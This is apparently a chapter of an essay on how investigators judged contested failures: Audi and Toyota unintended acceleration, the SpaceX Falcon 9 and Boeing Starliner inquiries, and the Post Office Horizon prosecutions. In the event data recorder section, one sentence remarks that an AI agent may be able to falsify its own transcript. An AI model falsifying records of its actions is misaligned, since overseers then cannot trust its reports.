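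Some Audi 5000s did surge. Faults in the idle-speed control system could push the car forward for up to two seconds. The surge was far short of full power, but it could startle a driver into pressing the wrong pedal. NHTSA's test centre had 32 people drive an Audi whose idle speed an experimenter could raise without warning, and one of them pressed the accelerator by mistake. In two similar experiments by John Tomerlin, two of 130 drivers and one of 169 made the same kind of error. In *Pedal Errors in Late-Model Automobiles*, Tomerlin and Vernoy (1990) later recorded 26 pedal errors in tests on stationary cars, 14 of them typical of unintended acceleration, and concluded that such errors were more common than people assumed. Even a rare error would cause many crashes among millions of drivers.

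Pedal layout also mattered. On the cars with high complaint rates that the researchers measured, the driver could press both pedals with one foot, and the car would move. Test drivers said this felt much like pressing the brake alone. The link was imperfect, as the Honda Civic had a similar layout and few complaints. Still, if an Audi driver presses the wrong pedal because the two are close together and feel alike, her mistake is the proximate cause, but the layout, for which Audi was responsible, may be a root cause. *Sudden Unintended Acceleration*, by the consultancy Safety Research & Strategies, strongly criticises carmakers and NHTSA for blaming drivers, but it also lists poor pedal placement and missing shift locks among the defects that induce driver error.

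Belt (2025), in *NHTSA's 1989 Pollard and Sussman Report Concluding Pedal Confusion is the Cause*, rejects the conclusion about the Audi and returns to the drivers' reports of ineffective brakes. Any rival explanation must also explain why the brakes worked afterwards and why there were almost no complaints about manual cars.

### How a driver can be wrong about her own foot

A driver who says "I was pressing the brake" knows that she meant to brake and that she pushed a pedal hard. But people rarely look at their feet while driving, so she infers which pedal it was from where her foot seemed to be and how the pedal felt.

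Pollard and Sussman collected several hypotheses from psychologists about how a sober, honest driver could press the accelerator and believe it was the brake. A driver whose brain is overloaded may remember the command sent to the leg rather than the movement the leg made, and nothing seems wrong because a pedal did go down. A concussion can erase memories of the moments before a crash, and people may fill the gap by assuming they braked, as they normally would. Some drivers may unconsciously revise a memory that would make the accident their fault. The study did not test these hypotheses, but they fit the experiments in which people sincerely gave plausible but wrong reasons for their own choices. The mistake is also hard to correct, because a driver who thinks she is braking will probably respond to a surge by pressing harder.

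Drivers who realise they hit the accelerator by mistake have little reason to write to a regulator, so complaint files overrepresent those who never noticed the mistake and suspect the car. Publicity adds to the effect, and Audi complaints peaked when network television discussed the problem. Thousands of sincere complaints are therefore weaker evidence of a defect than they appear.

According to a committee of the National Academies, NHTSA's defects office used criteria from the 1989 study to pick out likely pedal errors among new complaints, so that it could concentrate on other cases. This saved effort if the study was right, but a new defect whose symptoms resembled pedal error could escape attention for longer, and by then carmakers were changing how throttles worked.

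### Toyota's mats, pedals and electronics

From the 2002 model year, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the Camry's accelerator and throttle with electronics. Two sensors measured the pedal's position, and a computer controlled how far a motor opened the throttle. With this design, the argument that only a foot or the cruise control could open the throttle no longer applied.

In October 2009, Toyota announced a recall because floor mats could trap the accelerator. Another recall dealt with pedals that stuck, and both defects were real. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) counted more than seven million recalled vehicles and identified trapped pedals as the most likely cause of the rare, prolonged runaways at high speed. But most complaints involved cars that were stationary or moving slowly, and many people suspected the electronics.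 In March 2010, NHTSA asked NASA's Engineering and Safety Center to examine them.

NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)* (2011) describes a much deeper investigation than any Therac-25 hospital could have made. The team had the drawings and more than 280,000 lines of source code. It concentrated on the 2005 Camry, built models of the software, deliberately introduced faults, and exposed six cars bought from complainants to more electromagnetic interference than certification required. It never found a Toyota that would accelerate by itself on demand, so it had to work backwards from the design to look for ways this could happen without leaving a trouble code, the computer's record of a detected fault.

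The team found two hypothetical routes to unintended acceleration. In one, two electrical faults in the pedal sensors would imitate a pressed accelerator. The researcher David Gilbert had demonstrated a version of this in the laboratory. NASA also found a real short circuit in a complainant's pedal, where a tin whisker, a thin crystal that can grow from tin plating, had connected the two sensor signals. But a large unintended acceleration required a second fault after the first, and both needed precise resistances and the right timing.

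Warranty records were a good way to test whether this was happening on the road. Pairs of faults that narrowly missed those conditions would set trouble codes, and they should be far more common than pairs that met them exactly. If the double fault explained many complaints, the records should have contained many near misses. NHTSA and NASA found no sign of them. A review of 188 incidents in Camrys with the newer type of pedal sensor also found no relevant trouble codes and no evidence of either fault.

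The other route was a software malfunction that opened the throttle without triggering the computer's monitoring system. NASA looked for such a malfunction and found none, but it could not use an equivalent of the near-miss test because a software error might leave no trace. Like the Therac-25, the cars had no way to preserve the software's state before an incident.

NASA also compared complaints before and after Toyota introduced the electronic throttle. If the new system were causing most of the incidents, complaints should have risen across the models that received it. They rose slightly for some models, stayed the same for some and fell slightly for others. Complaints rose after publicity, so they are a poor measure of small changes, but a large effect from the electronics would have been hard to miss.

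NASA did not find the electronics to be a likely cause of large throttle openings, but warned that a lack of proof "does not vindicate the system". It also said that available data could not show how often drivers pressed the wrong pedal. Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, was less careful. Work Truck quoted him as saying "the verdict is in" and that there was "no electronic-based cause" for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. In the U.S. Department of Transportation's release, NASA's Michael Kirsch said only that his team had "found no evidence" of one.

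Safety Research & Strategies' *An Examination of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) criticized NHTSA for making it difficult to see how the agencies reached their conclusions. NHTSA had published its report with redactions in February and restored some of the material in April, but still withheld the warranty data while it considered a request for confidentiality.

### The event data recorders

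Event data recorders gave investigators evidence they had lacked in the Audi cases. A recorder stores a few readings from just before a crash, including the car's speed, the accelerator signal and whether the brake-light switch was on. Between March and August 2010, NHTSA inspected 58 Toyotas after crashes attributed to unintended acceleration.

| Finding | Cars |
|---|---|
| No usable recorder data | 6 |
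| Not unintended acceleration after all | 12 |
| Floor mat trapped the accelerator | 1 |
| Pedal misapplication most likely | 39 |

According to the recorders, 29 of the 39 drivers in the last group had not touched the brake, six had touched it only in the last second or so, and one had apparently pressed both pedals. NHTSA's summary gives no brake reading for the other three. In 35 of the cars, the accelerator reading stayed steady or increased. Twenty-four of the incidents happened during parking, and 31 of the drivers were 55 or older. An electronic fault should not depend on the driver's age, but older people may be more likely to own these models.

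Recorder data could support a driver's account as well as contradict it. In the floor-mat case, the accelerator reading stayed high and constant with the brake-light switch on throughout, and inspectors found evidence that a mat had held the pedal down after the driver released it. Recorders in the other cars would also have shown a high accelerator reading with the brake-light switch on if their drivers had been braking against an open throttle.

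The recorders contradicted only part of what most drivers said. NHTSA observed that a driver's apparently honest claim to have braked strongly suggests that she was pressing some pedal. The recorder showed which one. The driver could not change its data, whereas an AI agent may be able to falsify its own transcript.

However, a recorder can also be wrong. Its accelerator reading is a voltage, so two sensor faults that imitated a pressed pedal would be recorded as one. The brake-light switch is a better check because braking should turn it on regardless of the throttle. For the drivers' accounts to be right in the 29 cases where the recorder showed no braking, the throttle and the brake signal would both have had to fail in each car. A single computer error that corrupted both readings would be harder to rule out. NHTSA checked the recorders against independent instruments on a test track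 and found them accurate, but only in cars that were working properly.

Toyota's recorders of that period covered roughly the last five seconds before a crash, with readings about a second apart. They could miss a quick tap on the brake, and could not show how hard the driver pressed it or how any unexpected acceleration that lasted longer began. In December 2024, NHTSA issued a rule that extends the recording to 20 seconds before a crash, with ten readings a second.

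Five of the 58 cars' recorders held no data, apparently because the impacts were too mild to trigger them. Another car's recorder held data from a different collision, and investigators believed that someone had replaced the original recorder during $9,000 worth of repairs. NHTSA also chose cars that could record data before a crash, which excluded the 2005 Camry, the model that NASA had studied most closely.

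Toyota also controlled the means of reading its recorders. A commercial kit could already read those in many Chrysler, Ford and General Motors vehicles, but NHTSA had to use prototype readers for Toyotas, the first of which it received in March 2010. Critics disputed the readings. NHTSA compared them with the physical evidence from each crash, read the same recorder with every kit it had, and compared different versions of the software. It also investigated a fatal crash whose data people had publicly questioned, and found an explanation for the odd readings after the impact. These checks gave NHTSA good reason to trust the data, but NASA did not examine the recorders' integrity. US rules now require carmakers that install recorders to ensure that a tool for reading them is commercially available.

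### Bookout v. Toyota

Jean Bookout was driving a 2005 Camry in Oklahoma in September 2007 when it sped off a highway exit and crashed. She was badly hurt, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. The car left long skid marks, and Bookout said she had tried to stop. Toyota argued that she had pressed the wrong pedal. The 2005 Camry did not record what happened before a crash, so neither side had recorded data to settle the question.

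Bookout and the family of Schwarz sued Toyota. Their lawyers hired Michael Barr, an embedded software specialist who had examined Toyota's source code under strict confidentiality. He testified that the code was of poor quality and that a corrupted bit of memory could stop one of the computer's tasks, after which the throttle might stay open and the safety systems might not catch the fault. Tests in which engineers deliberately stopped the task supported his account. In October 2013, the jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation. The parties settled before the jury decided on punitive damages.

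Barr's evidence seriously weakened the claim that investigators had cleared the electronics. NASA had listed error-correcting memory among the protections against corrupted data. Barr testified that the 2005 Camry's main memory lacked it, and that NASA had relied on incorrect information from Toyota. If he was right, even independent investigators with full access to the code had accepted one of the manufacturer's statements without checking it.

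But the engineers had stopped the task themselves, just as AECL had wired in the switch failures it suspected at Hamilton, so their tests could not show that the fault had occurred in Bookout's car. The skid marks suggested that she was trying to stop, but a driver can lock the rear wheels with the parking brake while pressing the wrong pedal. The jury had to decide which account was more likely for one car. Its verdict did not establish that software had caused the other complaints, and it did not undermine the recorder data from the 39 crashes, which involved newer cars or other models.

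### What Toyota admitted in 2014

In March 2014, Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a US criminal investigation. Prosecutors charged it with wire fraud but deferred the prosecution. The company admitted misleading American consumers about two causes of unintended acceleration, trapped pedals and sticking pedals.

In late 2009, Toyota said that its floor-mat recall addressed the root cause of the problem. It already knew from its own tests that some models outside the recall were just as prone to trapping the pedal, and it had also hidden the sticking pedals from NHTSA. Floor mats did explain some incidents, but Toyota used that explanation to suggest that the problem was narrower than it knew. A regulator who tested only whether a mat could trap a pedal would have confirmed what Toyota said and missed the deception. It would have been more useful to investigate which other models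 had the same design and what else could hold a throttle open.

The admission gave investigators a reason to recheck any evidence that had come from Toyota, including the warranty records in which NHTSA and NASA had looked for near misses. NHTSA had asked for those records in May 2010, and Toyota had supplied nearly 430,000 repair claims the following month. However, the admission concerned mechanical defects and did not establish an electronic one. It also did not make it more likely that the drivers in the 39 crashes had been braking.

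## Falcon 9 and Starliner: contractors' explanations and NASA's reviews

Toyota hid defects it knew about, but a company can also investigate its own failure competently, explain most of it correctly, and err only about the role of its own decisions. SpaceX seems to have done this in its inquiry into the loss of a Falcon 9 rocket in 2015. The problem was worse with Boeing's Starliner, a capsule for carrying astronauts. Thrusters failed on its first two orbital flights, and Boeing and NASA went ahead with a third, with two people aboard, without having established the cause of the failures.

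In both cases, NASA was buying transport instead of building its own vehicles, so the companies knew the hardware best and were usually the first to explain what had gone wrong.

### How SpaceX arrived at the strut

On 28 June 2015, a Falcon 9 left Cape Canaveral on the CRS-7 mission with about two tonnes of supplies for the International Space Station. After 139 seconds, the liquid oxygen tank in the upper stage burst and the rocket broke up. The same version of the Falcon 9 had flown successfully 13 times before.

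The rules of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees commercial launches in the United States, put SpaceX in charge of the main inquiry, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA releases summary of investigation into SpaceX’s 2015 launch failure* (2018). SpaceX invited NASA, the FAA and the US Air Force to join its team. NASA's *SpaceX CRS-7 Accident Investigation Report* (2018), the public summary of a separate review, says NASA's representative came from its Launch Services Program, which buys rockets for valuable payloads, and had no vote.

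In a statement on 20 July, SpaceX said that it had more than 3,000 channels of telemetry, the measurements a rocket radios down in flight, and that only 0.893 seconds passed between the first sign of trouble and the loss of all signals. Its engineers spent thousands of hours lining up readings from different systems to the millisecond.

SpaceX concluded that a steel strut had snapped inside the Falcon 9's oxygen tank. The strut held one of the bottles of high-pressure helium that kept up the pressure as the tank emptied. According to SpaceX, the bottle broke loose, shot to the top of the tank and released its helium, and the tank burst.

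The strut was not an obvious cause of the failure. It was certified to withstand 10,000 pounds of force, but NASASpaceflight's *SpaceX Falcon 9 failure investigation focuses on COPV struts* (2015) reported that it broke at about 2,000. NASA's *SpaceX Details Preliminary Investigation Findings* (2015) quotes the company as saying that several thousand struts had flown and that photographs taken during assembly showed no visible flaw in this one. SpaceX therefore tested thousands more. SpacePolicyOnline's *Failed Strut Likely Cause of Falcon 9 Failure, But Investigation Continues* reported that a few broke far below their rated strength.

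These tests were better evidence than AECL's experiment with the Therac-25's microswitches, because SpaceX found weak struts without having to create the fault. But the tests showed only that such a strut could break at a low load, not why the one on CRS-7 had broken. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, told reporters that the strut was "the best explanation we can think of right now", according to SpaceNews, and stressed that the finding was preliminary. Ars Technica reported that he also said everyone agreed the strut was the likely cause. SpaceX had shown its results to the FAA and its commercial customers before making them public, but their agreement is little extra evidence if they all relied on the same analysis.

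### What NASA's reviewers added

In August 2015, NASA asked the Launch Services Program to act as an independent review team. The program was only partly independent, because it already had a representative on SpaceX's team, used SpaceX's test results, and was waiting to launch the Jason-3 satellite on the same version of the rocket. But its engineers built their own timeline from the telemetry and examined the rocket's systems separately from SpaceX, and NASA could reject any of the company's findings or repairs before Jason-3 flew.

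The reviewers looked for other explanations of the readings, and two of these involved a narrow gap around the pipe that carried liquid oxygen down through the kerosene tank to the engine. One was that kerosene had leaked into the gap and warmed the oxygen enough to make it boil and spurt upwards, but calculations quickly showed that the kerosene could not have supplied enough heat. The other was that oxygen had leaked into the gap. This would have let more heat through, and the first models suggested that it might have been enough.

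NASA built an apparatus to test this, using liquid nitrogen in place of the oxygen and a water bath in place of the kerosene, and planned to cover 15 combinations of leak and vent sizes. More heat got through, but still too little to start a spurt within the 0.8 to 0.9 seconds that the failure lasted.

The reviewers added candidates to the list and ran a test that could have refuted the strut theory or at least given it a serious rival, which is about as much as anyone can do about a bad lot of explanations. They accounted for all but nine of 115 telemetry indications from that last fraction of a second, and they agreed with SpaceX that the tank had ruptured and that a loose helium bottle was a credible cause.

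The SpaceX and NASA teams disagreed about why the bottle had come loose. SpaceX's team thought a "material defect" had most probably broken the rod end, a threaded eye bolt on the strut. NASA's team found this credible, but no more so than manufacturing damage, faulty installation, accidental damage from something else, or a break in another part of the strut.

NASA's main technical finding was that SpaceX's use of that rod end was a design error and a credible cause of the accident. The part was an industrial-grade casting, not aerospace grade, and SpaceX had put it where a break could destroy the rocket, in extreme cold and under the strains of flight. According to NASA, the company had not screened or tested the part adequately and had disregarded the manufacturer's recommended 4:1 factor of safety, which means using a part four times as strong as the expected load requires.

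A design flaw and a manufacturing defect are compatible explanations of the 2015 Falcon 9 failure, although a news report, *NASA Investigation Linked 2015 Falcon 9 Failure to Design Error*, presented them as alternatives. The casting may have been flawed, and SpaceX may also have been wrong to rely on castings that could be flawed without anyone noticing.

### Bad part, or bad choice of part?

Musk said SpaceX would test each strut individually instead of relying on outside certification. That was a sensible response if the strut was a bad part, because SpaceX then needed to find any others. Individual tests should also catch manufacturing damage, but they would not catch a strut that a technician later installed badly or knocked with a tool.

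If SpaceX had chosen the wrong part, it needed one strong enough to withstand a small flaw or a knock, and it needed to check where else it had made similar choices. NASA found another case in the wire ropes that supported the oxygen pipe. The manufacturer cautioned buyers to specify pre-stretched rope wherever length was critical, and SpaceX had not followed this advice. The ropes had nothing to do with the loss of CRS-7, and testing struts would not have revealed the problem. NASA addressed both problems with one recommendation, that SpaceX pay more attention to manufacturers' advice when using commercial parts in critical places.

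The description also affects who is responsible, because a defect is mostly the supplier's fault, while SpaceX chose the part. There is no sign that SpaceX's engineers slanted their conclusion for this reason. Their tests had turned up weak struts, and Musk declined to name the supplier to avoid recrimination. But the company had the most at stake in this step of the explanation, and an outsider disagreed with it.

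The manufacturer's 4:1 safety factor might not have saved the rocket. By SpaceX's figures, the strut broke at a fifth of its certified strength, so its margin was already about 5:1. NASA's public summary does not give the rod end's rating or the greatest load SpaceX expected it to bear, so the real margin may have been smaller. If the margin was as wide as SpaceX's figures imply, better screening would have helped more than a bigger safety factor.

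SpaceX and NASA corrected or mitigated every credible cause of the strut failure before Jason-3 flew, so they did not need to know which one was responsible. The satellite reached orbit in January 2016, but this is weak evidence that the repairs worked, because 13 flights had succeeded without them.

### Starliner's first two flights

In 2014, NASA hired both SpaceX and Boeing to carry astronauts to the space station, so that one company could keep flying if the other's vehicle could not. Boeing first launched Starliner into orbit in December 2019, without a crew. An error in the spacecraft's mission clock made it fire its thrusters far too much and enter the wrong orbit. It used up a lot of propellant, ten thrusters failed, and it never reached the station.

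This history comes from a February 2026 letter to staff by NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, which NASASpaceflight (2026) reported at length. Isaacman treats the thruster failures as a consequence of the clock error. That is a natural explanation, since overworked hardware often fails, but it does not establish how much use a Starliner thruster could withstand. At the time, an independent team reviewed the flight, and NASA said it would assess for itself how thorough Boeing's corrective plan was, rather than simply take Boeing's word.

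A different fault stopped the second attempt. During the countdown in August 2021, 13 of 24 valves controlling the flow of oxidizer, the chemical that lets the fuel burn, stuck closed. Boeing thought the most probable cause was a reaction between oxidizer and moisture. NASA reported that Boeing had begun corrective work before it finished verifying this, and that the team had left one valve unmoved to preserve the evidence. Starting a repair early can make sense if someone keeps checking the diagnosis, and the unmoved valve at least made that possible.

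Starliner flew again in May 2022 and reached the station, but three thrusters at the rear of its service module, which carries most of the propulsion, failed on the way. If the clock explanation was right and a software error had caused the earlier failures by overworking sound thrusters, a flight without that error should have gone better. It did, but it should not have lost three thrusters. Either the first explanation was incomplete or Starliner had a second thruster problem, and either was a good reason to keep investigating.

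Isaacman concluded that the two investigations often stopped at the proximate cause, applied a fix, or accepted the problem as an "unexplained anomaly", and that in some cases even the proximate cause was wrong. He was harsher when he spoke to reporters. Aerospace America quotes him as saying that the investigations often "stopped short of the proximate or the direct cause", which would mean they often failed to identify even the proximate cause.

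The programme accepted some anomalies as unexplained, without finding a root cause, partly because engineers had too little data to diagnose them properly. Briefly's *NASA says Boeing, leadership to blame for Starliner*, which carries an extract from a news story about NASA's investigation, says that Starliner sent telemetry at a low rate on both flights and did not store data on board.

### Closing an anomaly without knowing its cause

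Closing an anomaly means deciding that it needs no more work before the next flight, which can happen without establishing why it occurred. People easily confuse closing an anomaly with confirming its cause, because a plausible explanation is often enough to close it.

Closing an anomaly without confirming its cause can be reasonable. NASA did so with CRS-7, when it still had five or more credible reasons for the bottle coming loose and nine readings it could not fully explain. This was acceptable because the repairs covered all the credible causes. An unexplained thruster failure comes with no such list of causes, so flying again has to be justified another way, such as by having enough spare thrusters. Spares are enough only if a few thrusters fail at a time, and if heat is the cause, several in the same hot compartment may fail together.

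The 2022 flight may have made this harder to see. Starliner lost three thrusters and still docked, which looks like an early stage of the normalization of deviance, though two flights are weak evidence of a pattern.

If engineers close an anomaly because they lack data, they should at least make sure that the next flight records more. After the crewed flight, investigators still listed better telemetry sampling among the lessons.

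### The crewed flight and the tests at White Sands

Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched on Starliner on 5 June 2024 for a mission of eight to 14 days. As the spacecraft approached the station, its fault-detection software shut down five thrusters, and for a time the crew could not fully control its position and orientation. Troubleshooting restored four of the five thrusters, and Starliner docked.

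Engineers could not bring the thrusters indoors for inspection, so they ran another on the ground at NASA's White Sands Test Facility in New Mexico, using firing sequences like those of a return to Earth. According to Boeing's *Starliner thruster ground testing complete, data reviews underway* (2024), they then tried longer and more frequent pulses to get closer to the heat the thrusters had experienced in flight, and this reproduced the loss of thrust. As with Malfunction 54 at Tyler, they had to match the original conditions before they could reproduce the fault.

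The Space Review reported that when engineers took the thruster apart, they found that a Teflon seal in an oxidizer valve had swelled and was partly blocking the flow. Steve Stich, who managed NASA's Commercial Crew Program, said the propellant could also get hot enough to vaporise inside the thrusters' housings, called doghouses, which would weaken the thrust.

These results showed how a thruster could lose power, but not how much each effect had contributed in orbit. Stich acknowledged that the team could not prove it had reproduced on the ground what was happening in space. This uncertainty mattered a good deal to the decision about the crew, because a thruster might recover as it cooled if vaporised propellant was the main problem, but a seal that had swelled and stayed swollen might already be damaged and get worse on the way home.

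Boeing said in July that engineers would finish the case for bringing Wilmore and Williams home in Starliner. NASA decided against it, and the capsule returned without them in September. It landed safely, but a thruster on the crew capsule failed during the descent, leaving no spare to cover another failure. Two service-module thrusters also ran hotter than expected. The Space Review reported that controllers had disabled the software that would have shut off malfunctioning thrusters, and that Stich did not immediately know whether it would have shut these two off. The safe landing was therefore a poor test of whether the June failures would have recurred.

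### NASA's report and the responses to it

At first, the Commercial Crew Program investigated itself, which Isaacman later called "inconsistent with NASA's safety culture". In February 2025, NASA set up an investigation team from outside the programme. On 19 February 2026, NASA published the team's report, with redactions agreed with Boeing, and declared the flight a Type A mishap, its most serious category (NASA, 2026). A loss of $2 million is enough to qualify, and Isaacman put the loss from this flight at about 100 times that (SpacePolicyOnline, *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*, 2026).

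SpaceQ (2026) reproduces the investigators' main findings. For the five service-module thrusters, they named vaporising oxidizer, swollen Teflon seals and the demands of the guidance system as the most probable direct causes and contributing factors. Stich had described the first two in August 2024. For the thruster that failed during descent, they had only a "leading theory" that leftover propellant had formed a corrosive acid. Seven of the eight helium manifolds in the service module had also leaked, most probably because the oxidizer degraded their seals. The propulsion system had never had the backup that NASA required for the deorbit burn, and nobody identified this design flaw until shortly before the crewed launch.

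The root causes included Boeing's weak systems engineering and poor oversight of its subcontractors. The investigators also blamed NASA for a hands-off approach that limited the agency's knowledge of Starliner, and for a culture in the Commercial Crew Program that put Boeing's success ahead of technical rigour.

NASA accepted the report as final but said that work on the technical root cause was continuing. The investigators had faulted earlier teams for leaving causes unresolved and had not fully resolved the causes themselves, but this time NASA left the anomaly open. Isaacman said NASA would not fly another crew on Starliner until engineers had understood and corrected the technical causes and fully qualified the propulsion system. The next flight will carry only cargo and is due no earlier than January 2027.

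Boeing did not contest the findings. It thanked NASA and said in a statement that it had made "substantial progress on corrective actions" and significant changes to its culture. NASASpaceflight pointed out that the statement did not address the criticism of leadership. Progress on corrections is also hard to judge while the cause is still under investigation.

Isaacman had his own reasons to be frank. He took office in December 2025, so he was criticising other people's decisions, and he had twice flown on SpaceX's competing capsule. But the investigators finished their report the month before he arrived, and their criticism of NASA is more credible because NASA employed them.

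### Should contractors lead?

The Falcon 9 inquiry shows why a regulator might let the company investigate first. SpaceX had the telemetry, the people who understood it, and a large supply of struts to test to failure. It identified the strut in about three weeks, two weeks before NASA appointed its review team, and the reviewers confirmed most of its account. An outside body starting from nothing would have taken longer and still needed SpaceX's help. Aviation investigators also draw on manufacturers' expertise, but under rules that stop the manufacturer from running the inquiry.

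The argument is strongest for working out what physically happened and weaker for judging whether the company should have built the hardware that way, since the people with the most expertise may have made that decision or work for those who did. On CRS-7, NASA could make that judgement because it had recently certified the Falcon 9 for its own payloads and knew the rocket well. With Starliner, Isaacman said, NASA's "limited-touch" approach had left it without the knowledge to certify the spacecraft confidently. An agency without that knowledge can ask for a better explanation but will struggle to tell whether the one it gets is better.

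NASA also had less reason to press Boeing because it badly wanted a second way to reach the space station. Some staff told investigators they believed the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. A customer that wants the same answer as its contractor is a weak check, even if it is a separate organisation with the power to say no.

The comparison has limits. SpaceX had lost a whole rocket, so nobody could treat the problem as tolerable, whereas Starliner's 2022 flight had mostly succeeded. SpaceX's team also had thousands of readings from the last second of its flight, which NASA could reanalyze to reach its own view. Even so, the reviewers told SpaceX to rethink a new telemetry system for later Falcon 9s, because data still waiting in the flight computer could be lost in a sudden failure. A more independent team investigating Starliner's first two flights would have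 been as short of data as Boeing's team was.

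## The Post Office Horizon accounting system

NASA was a weak check on Boeing because it wanted Starliner to fly, and the Post Office was an even weaker check on Horizon, the accounting system it began installing in its branches in 1999. When money appeared to be missing, the people who ran the branches often said that the system was wrong. The Post Office owned Horizon and Fujitsu ran it, and both said it was sound. The Post Office accepted its supplier's assurances over the word of the people nearest to the missing money.

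According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions on a single day in April 2021. Parliament quashed most of the rest on 24 May 2024, through the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act. The Act covers categories of conviction instead of naming people, so officials had to work out afterwards whom it had cleared, and totals vary depending on which prosecutors are included. The Act left out cases that the Court of Appeal had already decided against the subpostmaster, and benefits fraud prosecutions brought by the Department for Work and Pensions. There were about 100 of those prosecutions, and the department's reviews of them were behind schedule in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP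 ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

### How a shortfall became a debt

Subpostmasters are self-employed people who run a Post Office branch under contract, often inside a shop. They and their assistants entered each transaction on a Horizon terminal, and the system calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. Every four or five weeks, at the end of a "trading period", the subpostmaster counted the cash and stock. If the count came to less than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall.

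The contract made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, or by their assistants. The Post Office acted as though this covered any shortfall a subpostmaster could not explain. Mr Justice Fraser rejected that reading in March 2019, in the first of two main judgments in a case brought by Alan Bates and 554 other subpostmasters. By then many subpostmasters had paid. A branch could not start a new trading period until the subpostmaster accepted the figure on the screen, and Horizon offered no way to dispute it, so those who disagreed had to ring a helpline. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, rang it 91 times. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000 and won in 2007, and its legal costs of £321,000 bankrupted him.

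Some subpostmasters who couldn't pay the shortfall declared cash they did not have so that they could open the next morning. That is false accounting, and many pleaded guilty to it. The plea then looked like an admission of theft, though it showed only that they had hidden the shortfall.

### Four explanations for missing money

A shortfall might have been caused by theft from the branch, a mistake at the counter, a software fault, or Fujitsu's staff altering the branch's accounts remotely, and each of these causes leaves different traces.

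| Explanation | What the records should show | Who held them |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Genuine transactions that add up, and perhaps unexplained money in the thief's accounts | Fujitsu, banks |
| User error | An entry that disagrees with a receipt or with a bank's own record | The branch, Fujitsu, the Post Office's clients |
| Software fault | Duplicated or missing entries, error messages, similar trouble at other branches | Fujitsu |
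| Remote alteration | Entries that nobody at the counter made, and logs of outside access | Fujitsu |

The Post Office usually responded to a suspicious shortfall with an audit. Its staff counted the branch's cash and compared it with the figure from Horizon, the system whose accuracy was in doubt. An audit could confirm that the two numbers differed but not why, because they would differ under all four explanations.

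Jo Hamilton's branch in South Warnborough, Hampshire, had a shortfall of about £36,000. The Post Office's investigator examined the Horizon printouts and her paperwork and reported finding no evidence of theft. The Post Office charged her with theft anyway, then dropped the charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting and agreed to repay the money.

Subpostmasters who blamed Horizon were also guessing at the cause, since most had seen only an unexpected figure on a screen. A few may well have been lying. A fair investigator would have tested their explanation and the Post Office's against the same records. Instead, the Post Office took its own explanation on trust and required subpostmasters to show where the money had gone, without requiring itself to show that any was missing.

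The number of convictions was itself a warning. Mayer Brown compare the 900 with 90 in the previous 11 years, or about eight a year before 1999 and more than 50 a year afterwards. The increase could have meant that the system was creating false shortfalls or, as the Post Office could reasonably have thought, that better accounting was exposing thefts that paper records had hidden. To find out which, someone needed to check whether the newly accused had the missing money or anything bought with it.

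### The Dalmellington bug

Mr Justice Fraser's second main judgment, in December 2019, dealt with Horizon itself, and he put the engineering details in the High Court's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019). One bug in the case is named after Dalmellington in Scotland, where a subpostmaster reported it in October 2015. It affected cash sent from a main branch to an "outreach" branch, a small part-time service in a place such as a village hall.

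1. The subpostmaster sealed £8,000 in a pouch with its own barcode, and Horizon recorded £8,000 leaving the main branch.
2. At the outreach branch, the user scanned the barcode and pressed Enter to accept the delivery. Horizon added £8,000 to the cash that the outreach branch should hold.
3. The delivery screen should then have closed, but the software left it open. The user pressed Enter again, and Horizon recorded the same pouch again.
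4. After four presses, Horizon expected £32,000 from a pouch that had contained £8,000. The branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

An auditor counting the cash would have found £24,000 less than Horizon recorded. The barcode shows that this money was never missing, because one pouch cannot arrive four times. A theft would have left one delivery on the record and less cash in the safe. The Post Office might still have called the extra presses user error, but a sound program would have rejected a barcode it had already accepted.

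Fujitsu then searched its records for other duplicated pouches and found 112 cases at 88 branches, going back to 2010. The search was simple, but only Fujitsu could run it. To the Post Office's credit, its ordinary accounting checks had caught most of the false shortfalls, and staff had already corrected 108 of the 112. But each correction made the problem look like a one-off slip at a single branch, so nobody traced the common cause for five years.

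### The presumption that a computer was working

English criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that a computer had been operating properly before a court could rely on its output. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, as Horizon was reaching the branches. Computer Weekly reports that the repeal followed a recommendation from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform.

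The presumption excuses the prosecution from proving that the computer worked until someone gives a reason to doubt it, though it does not formally require defendants to prove their innocence. The presumption is sensible for a shop's till, which plenty of people can examine. With Horizon, many of the reasons for doubt were in Fujitsu's Known Error Log, an internal list of faults and workarounds. Subpostmasters could not see the log, and most had never heard of it. A defendant who wanted such records had to explain what fault she was looking for, which was hard to do without the records.

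The Post Office accused Seema Misra, who ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, of stealing about £75,000. Her lawyers asked repeatedly for more Horizon data, then asked the court to halt the case because they had not received enough. The court refused. A jury convicted her in October 2010, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

It is doubtful how much of this the presumption itself caused. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* accepts that the presumption can in effect reverse the burden of proof, but its author knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. Prosecutors had separate duties to follow up evidence pointing away from the accused and to disclose what they found. In 2021 the Court of Appeal held that the Post Office had failed in these duties so badly that the prosecutions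 were an affront to the conscience of the court. It rejected three of the 42 appeals because it found that Horizon's reliability had not been essential to those convictions.

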